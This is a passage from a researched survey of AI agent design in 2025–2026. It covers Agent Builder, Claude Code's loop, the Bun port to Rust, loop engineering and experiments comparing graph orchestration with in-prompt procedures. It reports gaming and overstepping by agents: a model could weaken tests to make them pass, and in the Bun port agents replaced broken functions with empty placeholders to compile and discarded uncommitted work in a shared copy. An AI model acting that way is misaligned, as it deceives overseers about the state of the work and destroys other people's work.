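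This reversal is awkward but not quite a contradiction, because the guide addressed teams writing code, while a canvas lets lawyers and product managers see the same design as the engineers. Agent Builder could also export its graphs as code for the Agents SDK. Among the customers OpenAI quoted, Ramp, a financial technology company, said the canvas had cut the time for each revision by 70%, and LY Corporation said it had built its first workflow in under two hours. Neither said whether the finished systems made fewer mistakes. OpenAI included the tool in its standard model prices, so it would earn money when customers' workflows called its models.

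The next day, Chase (2025), in *Not Another Workflow Builder*, noted the irony and explained why LangChain had never built such a canvas. He thought visual builders were still too hard for most non-technical users, and that complicated jobs soon produced too many nodes and edges to manage. He expected the canvas to suit only jobs of middling complexity, and fewer of those over time. In his view, users could describe an agent for a simple job in plain language. Code was the better choice for complex jobs, and models were making it easier to write.

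Chase, too, had a stake in this forecast. He recommended LangGraph for the complex jobs, and Loughnane and Alexiuk point out in *No-Code Agent Builders* that LangChain released its own no-code Agent Builder on 29 October. He did acknowledge that some existing workflow builders, such as n8n and Flowise, solved a real problem and had found a market.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company announced the withdrawal of its canvas on 3 June 2026, eight months after the launch, and OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* confirms that the shutdown went ahead as scheduled. OpenAI directs users who want to keep their workflows as code to the Agents SDK, and those who prefer plain language to Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature for building agents and sharing them within an organisation.

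Those two replacements match the two sides of Chase's squeeze, but they do not prove he was right about the cause. OpenAI announced on the same day that it was ending its evaluation platform and reusable prompts, so the decision may have been part of a wider cut to its developer products. For some customers, the loss had little to do with graphs. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer who had used the hosted service for several clients wrote that running the supporting software himself would make the work uneconomic.

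OpenAI's instructions for moving to Workspace Agents also bear directly on the April dispute. Users can paste an exported workflow into ChatGPT and ask for an equivalent agent, but OpenAI warns that workflows with "strong determinism at their core" may not migrate faithfully. It tells users to test the new agent on typical inputs from the old workflow and compare the behaviour before using it.

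## The return of the open loop in coding agents, 2025–2026

In 2024 Chase recommended building in the middle of the spectrum between routers and autonomous agents. In *Deep Agents*, Chase (2025) wrote that the dominant design was also the simplest, a model calling tools in a loop. But he thought a bare loop produced "shallow" agents that could not plan or carry out long tasks. Products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had overcome this with detailed instructions, a planning tool, helper agents and access to files.

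Developers call the software that supplies such additions a harness. Anthropic uses the word for everything in Claude Code except the model. The harness gives the model its tools and determines what text reaches it.

AutoGPT had early versions of most of these parts, so a list of parts can't explain why it disappointed its users while later coding agents did not.

### One bug fix in Claude Code

Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers run Claude Code's loop inside their own programs. Anthropic illustrates the loop in its documentation with a request to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The program sends the request to the model along with the system instructions, the tool descriptions and any earlier conversation.

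The model first requests a run of the project's tests, which shows three failures. It then requests the contents of `auth.ts` and the test file. Reading changes nothing, so the program can fetch both files at once. In its third reply, the model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and another test run. The program runs these one at a time because both can change the project, and all three tests now pass. The model's fourth reply reports the fix and requests no tool, so the loop ends.

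The model, not the loop's programmer, chose the sequence "test, read, edit, test". If the first run had shown a missing package instead of a fault in the code, the model could have installed the package and never opened `auth.ts`. Agentless would still have searched for code to edit, because its three phases are fixed.

A developer can cap the number of turns, and the final reply counts as a turn. With a cap of two, this run would stop before the edit. With a cap of three, the program would repair the file but return an error instead of a final answer. A developer can also cap spending, though a run can slightly exceed that cap because the cost of a reply is known only after it arrives. Without either cap, the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools.

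According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, this kind of loop stops when Claude judges that it has finished or needs more context, so test results alone do not end or prolong the run. The model can also edit the test file, so it could make the tests pass by weakening them. A developer can prevent this with a hook, a piece of code that runs before each tool call and can reject it. If the hook rejects a call, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and usually tries something else.

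### What changed since AutoGPT

| Part | AutoGPT, spring 2023 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Current Claude models |
| Feedback | Command results, often just a confirmation that a file was saved | Test results, compiler errors and other command output |
| Memory | A shortened recent record and ten retrieved texts | The whole record until space runs out, then a summary; files of instructions and notes |
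| Task list | A "plan" field in each answer | A list the model updates, off by default for newer models |
| Helper agents | Commands to start other agents and exchange messages with them | Subagents with their own context windows |
| Stopping | A "task complete" command, the user or an optional cap | A reply without a tool request, the user or an optional cap |

The stopping rule has hardly changed, so it can't explain the better results. Better models are the most likely explanation. Mini-SWE-agent has few of the other components, yet with Claude Sonnet 4 it did far better than a similar plain-shell agent did with GPT-4 Turbo.

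Feedback from tests and compilers also matters, but it was not enough by itself. In 2024, SWE-agent could run tests but still failed on most of its problems. A weak model may not be able to use an error message. The better models of 2025 could make more use of the same messages, which programming produces constantly. When someone asked AutoGPT to increase their net worth, it had no comparable signal that a step had failed.

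#### Memory in files

Claude Code keeps the whole record in the prompt for as long as it fits. A context window of one million tokens holds about 125 times as much as GPT-4's standard window did in 2023. When the window is nearly full, the program replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit instructions from early in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the program includes with every request. The model can also write notes for later sessions, and each new session starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever is less.

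Coding agents keep their memory in files that a person can open and correct, whereas AutoGPT searched for similar texts, but their context windows can still fill up. A single file or tool result may be so large that it fills the window again immediately after each summary. Claude Code stops summarizing after a few attempts and reports an error, whereas AutoGPT might have read the same long file repeatedly.

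#### Helper agents and their cost

A subagent normally starts with an empty record, does one part of the job and returns a report. Suppose an agent has to read 40 files of 2,000 tokens each to find a fault. If it reads them itself, its record grows by 80,000 tokens, and the next 20 calls together resend 1.6 million tokens of file contents. If a subagent reads them and returns a 1,000-token report, those 20 calls resend only 20,000 tokens. But if the report leaves out the line that explains the fault, the main agent has to read the files again or work without it.

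Separate contexts save tokens in the main conversation, but the whole system may use far more. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents about 15 times as many, or nearly four times the single agent's use. These figures come from Anthropic's own systems, and the multi-agent one did web research, so the ratio for coding could be quite different.

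#### The task list comes and goes

BabyAGI's code took the top item from the task list and ran it, whereas the list in Claude Code didn't control what the agent did. Chase pointed out that the tool for writing the list only put the plan back into the model's context, which he considered a useful way to keep an agent on track. He copied the tool into Deep Agents, a harness he first built over a weekend as a general-purpose version of Claude Code.

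A year later LangChain removed the list from the default setup. In *Deep Agents v0.7*, Runkle (2026) reports that the company's tests on three models gave slightly better scores and lower costs without it. The same release dropped the built-in system prompt and shortened the tool descriptions, which cut the fixed part of the input by 65%, to about 2,000 tokens. In a comparison of the old and new versions on four models, none showed a clear change in success. Two used clearly fewer tokens, but one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost significantly more, largely because of two difficult tasks.

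Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code, which now provides its task-list tools by default only on Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models keep track of long jobs without a written list. Runkle also cites Anthropic's report that it cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on coding tests.

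By the summer of 2026, two of the four additions that Chase singled out in 2025 had shrunk or disappeared from the defaults. This supports the argument that better models make hand-built aids unnecessary, at least when the aids only remind the model of something. Runkle still recommends the list for very long jobs, for weaker models and for products that show users the agent's progress.

### Framework, runtime and harness

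By October 2025 LangChain maintained three overlapping packages, and Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, tried to explain how they differed.

| Layer | What it supplies | LangChain's package | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Ready-made instructions, file tools, planning aids and subagents | Deep Agents | Claude Agent SDK |
| Framework | Standard building blocks, including the agent loop | LangChain | OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI |
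| Runtime | Saved state, recovery from crashes, pauses for a person | LangGraph | Temporal, Inngest |

Each of LangChain's packages runs on top of the one below it. A developer who wants Deep Agents to fix the tests in `auth.ts`, but wants to see every edit first, could write:

```
agent = create_deep_agent(
    model="anthropic:claude-sonnet-5",
    interrupt_on={"edit_file": True},
    checkpointer=checkpointer,
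)
```

The harness gives the model a tool for editing files, and the framework runs the loop. When the model calls that tool, LangGraph saves the state and waits, as it waited for the clerk in the refund example. The developer has drawn no nodes or edges, and the model still chooses which files to read, what to change and when to run the tests.

Using LangGraph no longer necessarily means restricting the model. Deep Agents uses it to save state and pause execution in a loop where the model chooses each step. According to the Deep Agents README, "the agent can do anything its tools allow", and developers should set limits on the tools or the sandbox. A company that reports using LangGraph could be running a fixed workflow or an open loop, so the library's popularity is poor evidence that developers prefer fixed paths.

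Chase admitted that the boundaries were blurry and that LangGraph was probably both a runtime and a framework. The terms have kept shifting, and LangChain now describes `create_agent`, the ready-made loop in its framework, as "a minimal agent harness". Keeping a run going and determining its next step are the two functions that matter to distinguish for control, though a single library can do both.

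### Longer tasks

The best-known evidence that open loops can now sustain longer work comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

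A model with a five-hour horizon still fails half of five-hour tasks, so a company can't use the figure to decide what to leave unattended. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks cannot measure them well, and the leading model had reached that limit by spring 2026. The results are consistent with the view that the loop came back because models improved, but they compare models rather than agent designs, so they don't show that a loop does better than a workflow.

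### The Bun port

A much larger project was the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how Bun's creator used Claude Code to translate 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

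Sumner wanted Rust because many of Bun's crashes came from memory mistakes, such as using memory after the program had released it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Bun's test suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could check the new version without changes. On Linux the suite makes about 1.39 million checks.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had the result written to a file for the other agents to follow. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. The work then went through about 50 workflows, covering stages such as translating files, repairing compiler errors and fixing failed tests. He had Claude write or change these workflows as he went along.

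Within a workflow, one agent did a piece of work, two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. At the busiest point, 16 such groups, or 64 agents, ran at once. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

In one case, the new code handed a block of memory to another library to release later, but Rust released the block almost immediately. The library would have kept using the block and then released it again. The compiler reported no problems, but a reviewer found the fault.

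The agents' remaining freedom caused several problems. Some ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work in a shared copy of the project, so Sumner forbade those commands in the workflow. When he asked for all the code to compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and this behaviour stopped within hours.

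He wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" for tests that could use up the machine's network connections or start about 10,000 processes, so he used operating-system limits. The machine still ran out of disk space several times.

The agents worked from compiler errors and failing tests, so their progress could be measured. One stage began with about 16,000 compiler errors. Later, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version when the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

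At Anthropic's list prices, the port would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of original code. Cached text made up 92% of the tokens the agents read, so the bill would have been much higher without the discount for caching. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Nobody tested that estimate, and he says the realistic alternative was not to attempt the port.

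The test suite missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the port, all of which his team has since fixed. One came from a check that looked almost identical in both languages. Zig always ran the code inside the check, but the Rust compiler removed it from release builds, along with a step that the program needed. Debug builds worked normally.

Sumner wrote that Claude Code had run on the new version since June. Willison (2026) provided some outside confirmation when he searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been publicly released. This supports the claim about deployment but is little evidence of the code's quality.

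The port is strong evidence that agents can do a very large job when a reference version and a thorough test suite already exist, but few projects have both. The port is weaker evidence for the open loop alone, because Sumner's workflows fixed the order of work and review, and the agents chose their own steps only within each stage. This resembles the mixed design Chase described in April 2025, except that a model also wrote much of the outer structure.

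### Loops that prompt agents

In 2026 some developers began to automate deciding what to give the agents next, which Sumner had done by hand. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software development, traces the trend to remarks by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, and the developer Peter Steinberger. Cherny said he no longer prompted Claude himself but wrote loops that did.

The essay *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, June 2026) describes such a loop. Every morning, a scheduled run reads the previous day's failed tests, the open problem reports and the recent code changes, and writes its findings to a file. For each finding worth pursuing, one agent drafts a repair in a separate copy of the project, and another reviews it. The system then submits the repair for inclusion in the project and leaves anything it couldn't handle for Osmani.

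The file records what the agents have tried, what passed and what remains, so the next morning's run can continue from there. Osmani insists on keeping it on disk because the model retains nothing between runs. The outer sequence is close to a workflow, since he chose its stages in advance, but each agent still works in an open loop.

Osmani considers the separation of writer and checker the most useful part of the design, because a model grades its own work too leniently. Claude Code's `/goal` command applies this separation to deciding when to stop. The user states a condition, such as all the tests in one folder passing, and after every turn a second, smaller model judges whether the agent has met it. This addresses the weakness in the `auth.ts` run, where the model that made the repair also decided that it had finished. The second model can also be wrong, and Osmani warns that a report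 of "done" still doesn't prove the work is finished.

He also warns, without giving figures, that helpers add to the cost because each makes its own model calls, and he recommends a second opinion only where it is worth paying for. He works on Claude Code at Anthropic, according to *Profile of a curious engineer*, a page on his own website. Anthropic earns more when customers run more agents, so his caution is more credible than his enthusiasm. He says the quality of his own product would suffer if he stopped reviewing the code himself.

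Steinberger also created OpenClaw, an open-source agent that took the open loop beyond programming. People run it on their own computers and instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can use files, a web browser and the command line, and it can start on a timer to look for work without a new message. Its scope is close to that of AutoGPT in 2023, but it uses stronger models and is much easier to instruct.

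Its users get less help from the feedback that made coding agents practical. If the agent sends an email to the wrong person or misunderstands a request to cancel a booking, no test fails. Such mistakes are also harder to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic notes that these copies cannot reverse actions on outside systems. Much of what people ask a personal assistant to do involves such actions.

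## Experiments of 2026 on whether an external graph still helps

Coding suits an open loop because nobody can say in advance where a fault lies, but an insurer already knows how it wants to handle a claim. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 did not settle whether a graph helps a strong model with such work, because the structured systems usually contained knowledge of the procedure that the free ones lacked. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, removed that difference by giving one model the same procedure in its prompt and, separately, as an external graph. They concluded that the graph was "actively harmful".

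### The same procedure as a graph and as a prompt

The April paper uses three customer-service procedures written as flowcharts: travel booking (14 nodes), technical support for the video-call program Zoom (14 nodes), and insurance claims (55 nodes). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent throughout.

In the LangGraph version, each node of the flowchart became a node of the graph. When a run reached one of the agent's nodes, the orchestrator added that node's instructions to the model's prompt. At decision hubs, which were nodes with several outgoing edges, the orchestrator made an extra model call to pick an edge based on the conversation. The first hub in travel booking, for example, checked whether the customer had given a destination, dates, the number of travellers and a budget. Depending on the edge picked, the agent next asked for a missing detail, clarified an unclear one, presented trips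 or said goodbye.

In the other version, the prompt contained the entire flowchart as numbered steps, and the model had to infer its current step from the conversation. This is an in-context procedure, like the Routines that Zeng and colleagues tested. Even the insurance flowchart took only about 4,000 tokens.

Claude Sonnet also played the customers. Each customer was given a personality and a trip, fault or claim, but not the flowchart. Claude Sonnet then scored each finished conversation from 1 to 5 on task success, accuracy, consistency, handling of difficulties and naturalness, without being told which version had produced it. Dennis and colleagues counted a task-success score of 3 or less as a failure. They ran 200 conversations for each version of each procedure. The last three columns give averages per conversation.

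| Procedure | Version | Failures | Model calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Graph | 48 (24%) | 10.8 | 17,645 | $0.077 |
| Travel | Prompt | 23 (11.5%) | 8.7 | 27,687 | $0.103 |
| Zoom | Graph | 18 (9%) | 9.4 | 12,517 | $0.054 |
| Zoom | Prompt | 1 (0.5%) | 6.9 | 21,429 | $0.076 |
| Insurance | Graph | 34 (17%) | 17.3 | 42,876 | $0.174 |
| Insurance | Prompt | 10 (5%) | 10.0 | 68,132 | $0.223 |

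The prompt version also had the higher average on all five criteria in all three procedures, by margins too large to put down to chance. It made fewer calls because it needed none for routing, but every call included the whole flowchart, so it cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much. The graph was still cheaper per successful conversation, at 21 cents against 23 in insurance. But for an extra 4.9 cents per insurance conversation, the prompt version had 12 fewer failures in every 100, so preventing each failure cost about 41 cents, far less than paying a clerk to rescue a stalled claim.

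The price difference is uncertain. The calculation uses Anthropic's full price for input, and caching would probably narrow the gap. But *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper published in May, gives higher costs for the prompt version, $0.133 for travel and $0.103 for Zoom, and the same costs as before for the graph. It also reports that insurance conversations took an average of 121 seconds with the graph and 53 with the prompt.

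### One insurance claim in the graph

One of the 34 failed insurance conversations had a simulated customer named David Garcia, whose car had hit a deer on a country road at night. The damage was about $3,951 and his deductible was $750, so his claim was worth roughly $3,200.

The agent first checked David's identity, confirmed that he had the premium policy, and collected the location, the circumstances and a description of the damage. David said he would rather use his own repair shop and asked how long the process would take, and the agent gave him a timeline. The orchestrator then moved to a node for determining coverage, where the agent asked for information David had already provided. The conversation kept repeating itself and stopped after 20 turns without a settlement, and the judge gave it 2 for task success. The same model, with the whole flowchart in its prompt, settled the same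 claim in 26 turns and scored 5.

A routing mistake in a graph has lasting effects because it changes the instructions the model receives next. At the coverage node, David's agent had instructions for determining coverage but none for settling the claim. It could leave that node only through a later routing decision, which could also be wrong. A mistake at intake would affect more steps. If the model classed the deer accident as damage to property, the agent would ask the wrong questions at the following nodes and then judge coverage under the wrong part of the policy. A model given the whole flowchart can also misjudge which step it is on, but its next call includes every step, so it has a chance to return to the right one.

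Even fairly accurate routing could produce these results. The insurance conversations run through the graph had about 13 agent turns and 17 model calls, which leaves roughly four calls for routing. If routing errors were independent, each one made the conversation fail, and nothing else caused failures, then 17% of conversations would fail with 95% to 96% of routing decisions correct.

Dennis and colleagues say the graph "fragments" the model's reasoning, because each reply follows the instructions of a single node. Their token counts suggest that the model in the graph version still saw the conversation, but not the rest of the procedure. An average insurance call used about 6,800 tokens in the prompt version, some 4,000 of them for the flowchart. The remaining 2,800 are close to the graph version's average of 2,500.

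### A second judge

Claude wrote the agent's lines, played the customer and graded the conversations. Language models tend to prefer their own writing, so Dennis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations with the same instructions. Of the 15 comparisons, 11 still significantly favoured the prompt and none favoured the graph. The prompt scored better on task success, accuracy and consistency in all three procedures.

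The gap in naturalness largely vanished with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Claude had given a 5 to all 400 travel and Zoom conversations in the prompt version, despite the instruction that a 5 "should be rare". GPT-4.1 scored both versions close to 4 in every procedure, with a difference of at most 0.06. The judges also disagreed about the handling of difficulties. The instructions cap this score at 3 if the customer posed no challenge, even when the conversation went smoothly. GPT-4.1 appears to have applied the cap often, since it gave both Zoom versions about 3.5, while Claude gave the prompt version an average of 5.00.

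The failure rates in the table are based on Claude's scores alone. GPT-4.1 found smaller differences in task success (0.20 points in travel, against Claude's 0.35). *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026), another paper on the same three procedures, found that the two judges interpreted task success differently. Claude marked an agent down for contradicting itself, while GPT-4.1 gave more weight to whether the conversation had followed the form of the procedure.

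That paper also shows why reaching an end state is a poor test of following a procedure. It tested small models trained with a method that adjusts only a few parameters. The models reached an end state in at least 95.5% of travel conversations, but they often skipped decisions or lacked required information when they got there. Their average task-success scores ranged from 2.1 to 2.5 with Claude as the judge and from 3.1 to 3.7 with GPT-4.1. In the April experiment, a customer giving up also counted as an end state, and the published scoring prompt doesn't include the flowchart, so a judge could not check each move against it.

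### Talk without tools

The April experiment had a model choose the branch at every hub, whereas StateFlow used ordinary code. Code could have made some of the experiment's choices too. Once a model has extracted the destination, dates, number of travellers and budget, one line of code can check that none is missing. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding a model call at every fork, but much weaker evidence against graphs in which code chooses branches from data.

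Dennis and colleagues expect similar failures in any system that gives a model one node's instructions at a time and uses further model calls for routing. A result in their companion paper makes this doubtful. A model with three billion parameters ran the same travel flowchart under an orchestrator that supplied each node's instructions and chose the route. It failed 4.5% of the time, compared with 24% for Sonnet 4.5 under LangGraph and 11.5% for Sonnet 4.5 with the full prompt. Its average task-success score was lower than Sonnet's under LangGraph (3.93 against 4.17), so more of its conversations were adequate but not excellent. Still, if a much weaker model can avoid most failures with an orchestrator, some of Sonnet's failures probably came from how this particular LangGraph system was built.

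The simulated customers also made mistakes. In the successful version of the deer claim, the agent told David that he had premium cover, and he replied as if correcting it, saying that he had premium cover. In a travel example, a customer gave the budget for four friends as €2,600 and later objected that this was the amount per person. Dennis and colleagues say the graph lost this information, but in the published excerpt the customer had not given it earlier.

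The agents had no tools in any of the 1,200 conversations, so they could not take real actions. An agent could say it had booked a trip without contacting an airline, or discuss a settlement without being able to pay one. The experiment therefore could not test guarantees like the clerk's approval in the shop's refund graph. The scoring also did not cover facts beyond what the customer had said. In an example from the companion paper, which used the same criteria, an agent scored 5 for task success after placing Kyoto's Gion Festival, which is held in July, in late May or early June.

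Dennis and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They used invented procedures, simulated users and a single framework, and they write that an orchestrator may still help when an agent's tools interact with outside systems, when different steps need different models, or when the model is weaker. Their practical advice, which is more modest than their title, is to try putting the procedure in the prompt before adopting a framework, provided it fits in the context window. Google has given developers nearly the opposite advice for its own framework, ADK.

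Four of the paper's five authors work for i14. The company develops new model designs and helps businesses create specialised models, which it can host, according to *i14*, a profile by the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab. i14 would benefit if businesses gave up orchestration frameworks, but less so if they sent long prompts to Anthropic instead. This makes the April result somewhat more credible than if it had favoured i14's own approach.

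The companion paper does favour that approach. Dennis and colleagues had Claude generate thousands of conversations that followed paths through the flowcharts, then trained small open models on them until the models could follow the procedure without a graph or a long prompt. A model with eight billion parameters failed 9% of the insurance conversations, compared with 5% for the prompt version and 17% for the graph version. They estimate that such models cost 128 to 462 times less per conversation than the prompt version, assuming that a rented processor at $2.50 an hour is always busy. An insurer would pay $60 a day for the processor regardless of use, about the cost of 270 conversations with the prompt version. Each change to the procedure also requires retraining, which takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight of Nvidia's H200 processors or three to four hours on one older A100.

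### When code chooses the branch

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), published three months earlier, had reached the opposite conclusion. The experiment covered procedures for online shopping, loan applications and telecommunications, with 41 tools and 703 simulated conversations. In one version, the model received the whole procedure as if-then rules in its prompt, together with every tool. In the other, it received one node at a time, with only that node's tools, and after each tool call, code chose the next node based on the result. In the loan procedure, for instance, a risk level of "acceptable" leads to node 7 and "high" leads to node 8.

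The scoring did not involve a judge. If the agent omitted, added or misplaced a tool call, the conversation scored zero. Otherwise its score was the share of tool inputs that were correct, so an agent that made the right four calls with nine of ten inputs correct would score 0.9. Each cell below gives the average score with the prompt, then with the graph.

| Model | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | The customer lacks information |
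|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871, 0.873 | 0.511, 0.857 | 0.309, 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720, 0.718 | 0.326, 0.816 | 0.263, 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234, 0.504 | 0.285, 0.776 | 0.240, 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237, 0.311 | 0.264, 0.345 | 0.256, 0.332 |

When nothing went wrong, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each followed the procedure as well with the full prompt as with the graph. The graph made a large difference when a tool failed. Balaji and colleagues found that agents with the full prompt often carried on after a failure or without a required input, whereas agents in the graph stopped. If a credit check failed, for example, an agent with the full prompt could still call the risk-assessment tool, but an agent in the graph did not yet have that tool.

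This advantage comes partly from permissions, which code can also enforce in an open loop. Balaji and colleagues did not test an open loop with permission checks, so their results don't separate the effect of showing the model one step at a time from the effect of withholding tools.

The two experiments differ too much for either result to refute the other. Dennis and colleagues used a stronger model, gave it no tools and let it choose the branches in the graph. Balaji and colleagues used models from 2024 with tools that could fail, and chose the branches in code. Sonnet 4.5 with the full prompt might have stopped correctly after a failed tool call, but neither team tested this. The tools in the Balaji experiment returned prepared answers, so no loans or orders were at stake there either. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses the one-node-at-a-time design on more than 6,000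 customer calls a day, so they had a commercial reason to want it to do better.

*GraphMind* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in computer services by following a graph of past repairs. It compares the system's orchestrator with GitHub Copilot, a general-purpose agent, on the same graph and tools, and takes the results as support for structured orchestration. It also concedes that Copilot was not configured to move through the graph step by step, so the comparison was not controlled.

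### A graph that only advises

*Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), from a team at Google, tested a graph that doesn't restrict the model at all. The nodes stand for tool calls, reasoning steps or states, and each edge carries a note on when to take it, how to proceed and what to avoid. In a simulation where the agent manages a lender's finances, for example, one edge might lead from forecasting cash to raising money. Its note would advise requesting funds early, because they take months to arrive, and warn against making a second request while one is pending.

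Before each action, code matches the agent's last action to a node and collects the edges up to two moves ahead. In a separate call, the same model uses those edges and the last three steps to write advice for the current situation. In the paper's notation, the agent then draws its action *a*ₜ from *P*(· | *q*, *T*ₜ, *g*ₜ), where *q* is the task, *T*ₜ the record so far and *g*ₜ the advice. Plain ReAct is the same loop without the advice. The agent may ignore the advice, so this graph offers none of the guarantees of LangGraph's edges.

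The graph can also change between runs. After the agent attempts a batch of training tasks, a model compares the failed attempts with the successful ones and proposes adding, changing or deleting nodes and edges. The system keeps the revised graph if it does at least as well as the old one on a separate set of tasks. Otherwise it returns to the old graph and records the rejected changes so that the model can avoid proposing them again.

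Lu and colleagues compared ReAct with and without this guidance on six tests. The table shows five of them: factual questions (HotpotQA), conversations with instructions to remember (MultiChallenge), professional assignments (GDPval), household chores (ALFWorld) and calls to software functions (BFCL). Each cell gives the score without the graph, then with it. An asterisk marks pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

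| Model | HotpotQA | MultiChallenge | GDPval | ALFWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6, 74.5 | 83.7, 89.8 | 46.2, 51.5 | 86.6, 93.3 | 61, 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9, 87.3 | 88.0, 95.8 | 56.4, 78.8* | 94.8, 100* | 59, 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.1, 84.5 | 81.3, 91.6 | 59.3, 64.4 | 82.8, 94.0* | 56, 67 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.7, 74.4 | 68.1, 86.8* | 57.2, 71.2 | 26.1, 39.6 | 52, 60 |

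The sixth test, τ-bench, is the closest to the online shop. The agent serves retail customers under a store's policy and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The graph raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 72% to 80% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 31% to 44%.

Across six tests and four models, the intervals overlap in 19 of 24 comparisons and just touch in another. Most of the gains are therefore uncertain individually, including every gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the score was higher with the graph in 23 of the 24 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to luck even though the comparisons are not fully independent, since the four models were run on the same tests.

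Plain ReAct is a weak baseline because it had no access to the lessons of the training tasks. Lu and colleagues also tested six other ways of using those lessons, such as retrieving old runs or writing general tips. The graph outperformed the best of the other methods in 19 of the 24 comparisons, often by very little, and tied in two. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in ALFWorld, its lead over the runner-up was one game out of 134.

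The experiment closest to the April comparison used Gemini 3.5 Flash and placed the whole graph in the agent's prompt, without the separate advice. On a subset of ALFWorld tasks, this lowered success from 72.6% to 70.3%, while advice based on nearby edges raised it to 81.5%. Advice based on the whole graph lowered it to 54.5%, so an extra model call did not help by itself. These results are some evidence against the claim that a model always does better when given the entire procedure. Advice based on nearby edges used 55% more tokens than no graph, even though the agent needed fewer steps.

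The finance simulation, which lasts up to 132 months and includes three crises, shows what useful advice can change. Money arrives one to six months after the agent asks for it. In one run without a graph, Grok 4.1 Fast had $14.2 million in cash in month 31 and wrote that there was no risk of bankruptcy. A month later it had $6.2 million and asked for new funds. By month 33 it had less than $700,000, and the simulator rejected its second request because the first was still pending.

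With the graph, the share of runs that survived all 132 months rose from 26% to 40% for Grok, from 44% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 6% to 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No Gemini 3.5 Flash run survived, with or without the graph. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly larger than chance would produce. The average value of Claude's companies was lower with the graph, $70 million compared with $79 million without it, even though more of them survived. In a separate experiment on the same simulation, 17 of 20 test runs survived with a graph developed over ten rounds of revision, and none survived without a graph.

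A poor graph lowered the agent's success rate much more than a good one raised it. On a set of 56 MultiChallenge conversations, the agent succeeded in 49 without a graph and in only 33 with one that experts had written by hand. It succeeded in 52 with the same graph after repeated revision and testing, and in 51 with a graph that the system built from scratch.

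## Putting the control flow back into code: ADK 2.0 and Graph Harness, 2026

The graph that Google's researchers tested in *Procedural Graphs* only advised the model. Version 2.0 of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for developers, instead has a workflow runtime that executes a graph that the programmer defines. Google released version 2.0 for general use in Python on 19 May 2026, in Go on 30 June and in TypeScript on 21 August.

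The first version of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) could run simple workflows, with steps in sequence or in parallel. Programmers who wanted more control had to write custom tools or hand the work to a separate service. The package description for ADK 2.0 lists routing, loops, retries, saved state and pauses for human input among the new runtime's features. LangGraph already offered most of these.

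Google argues that if a business process requires step B to follow step A, there is no reason to wait for a model to infer that B comes next. Asking the model takes time and tokens, and the model will sometimes get it wrong. Google writes that an agent asked to carry out a standard process 100 times might produce exactly the desired outcome 95 times. In the other five, it could skip a step, or dismiss a failure as irrelevant and carry on.

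The figure of 95 is an illustration, not a test result. It is plausible, since an agent that obeyed each of five instructions 99% of the time would obey all five in about 95% of runs if its lapses were independent. But the results of Balaji and colleagues show that the true rate depends heavily on the model and on whether anything goes wrong.

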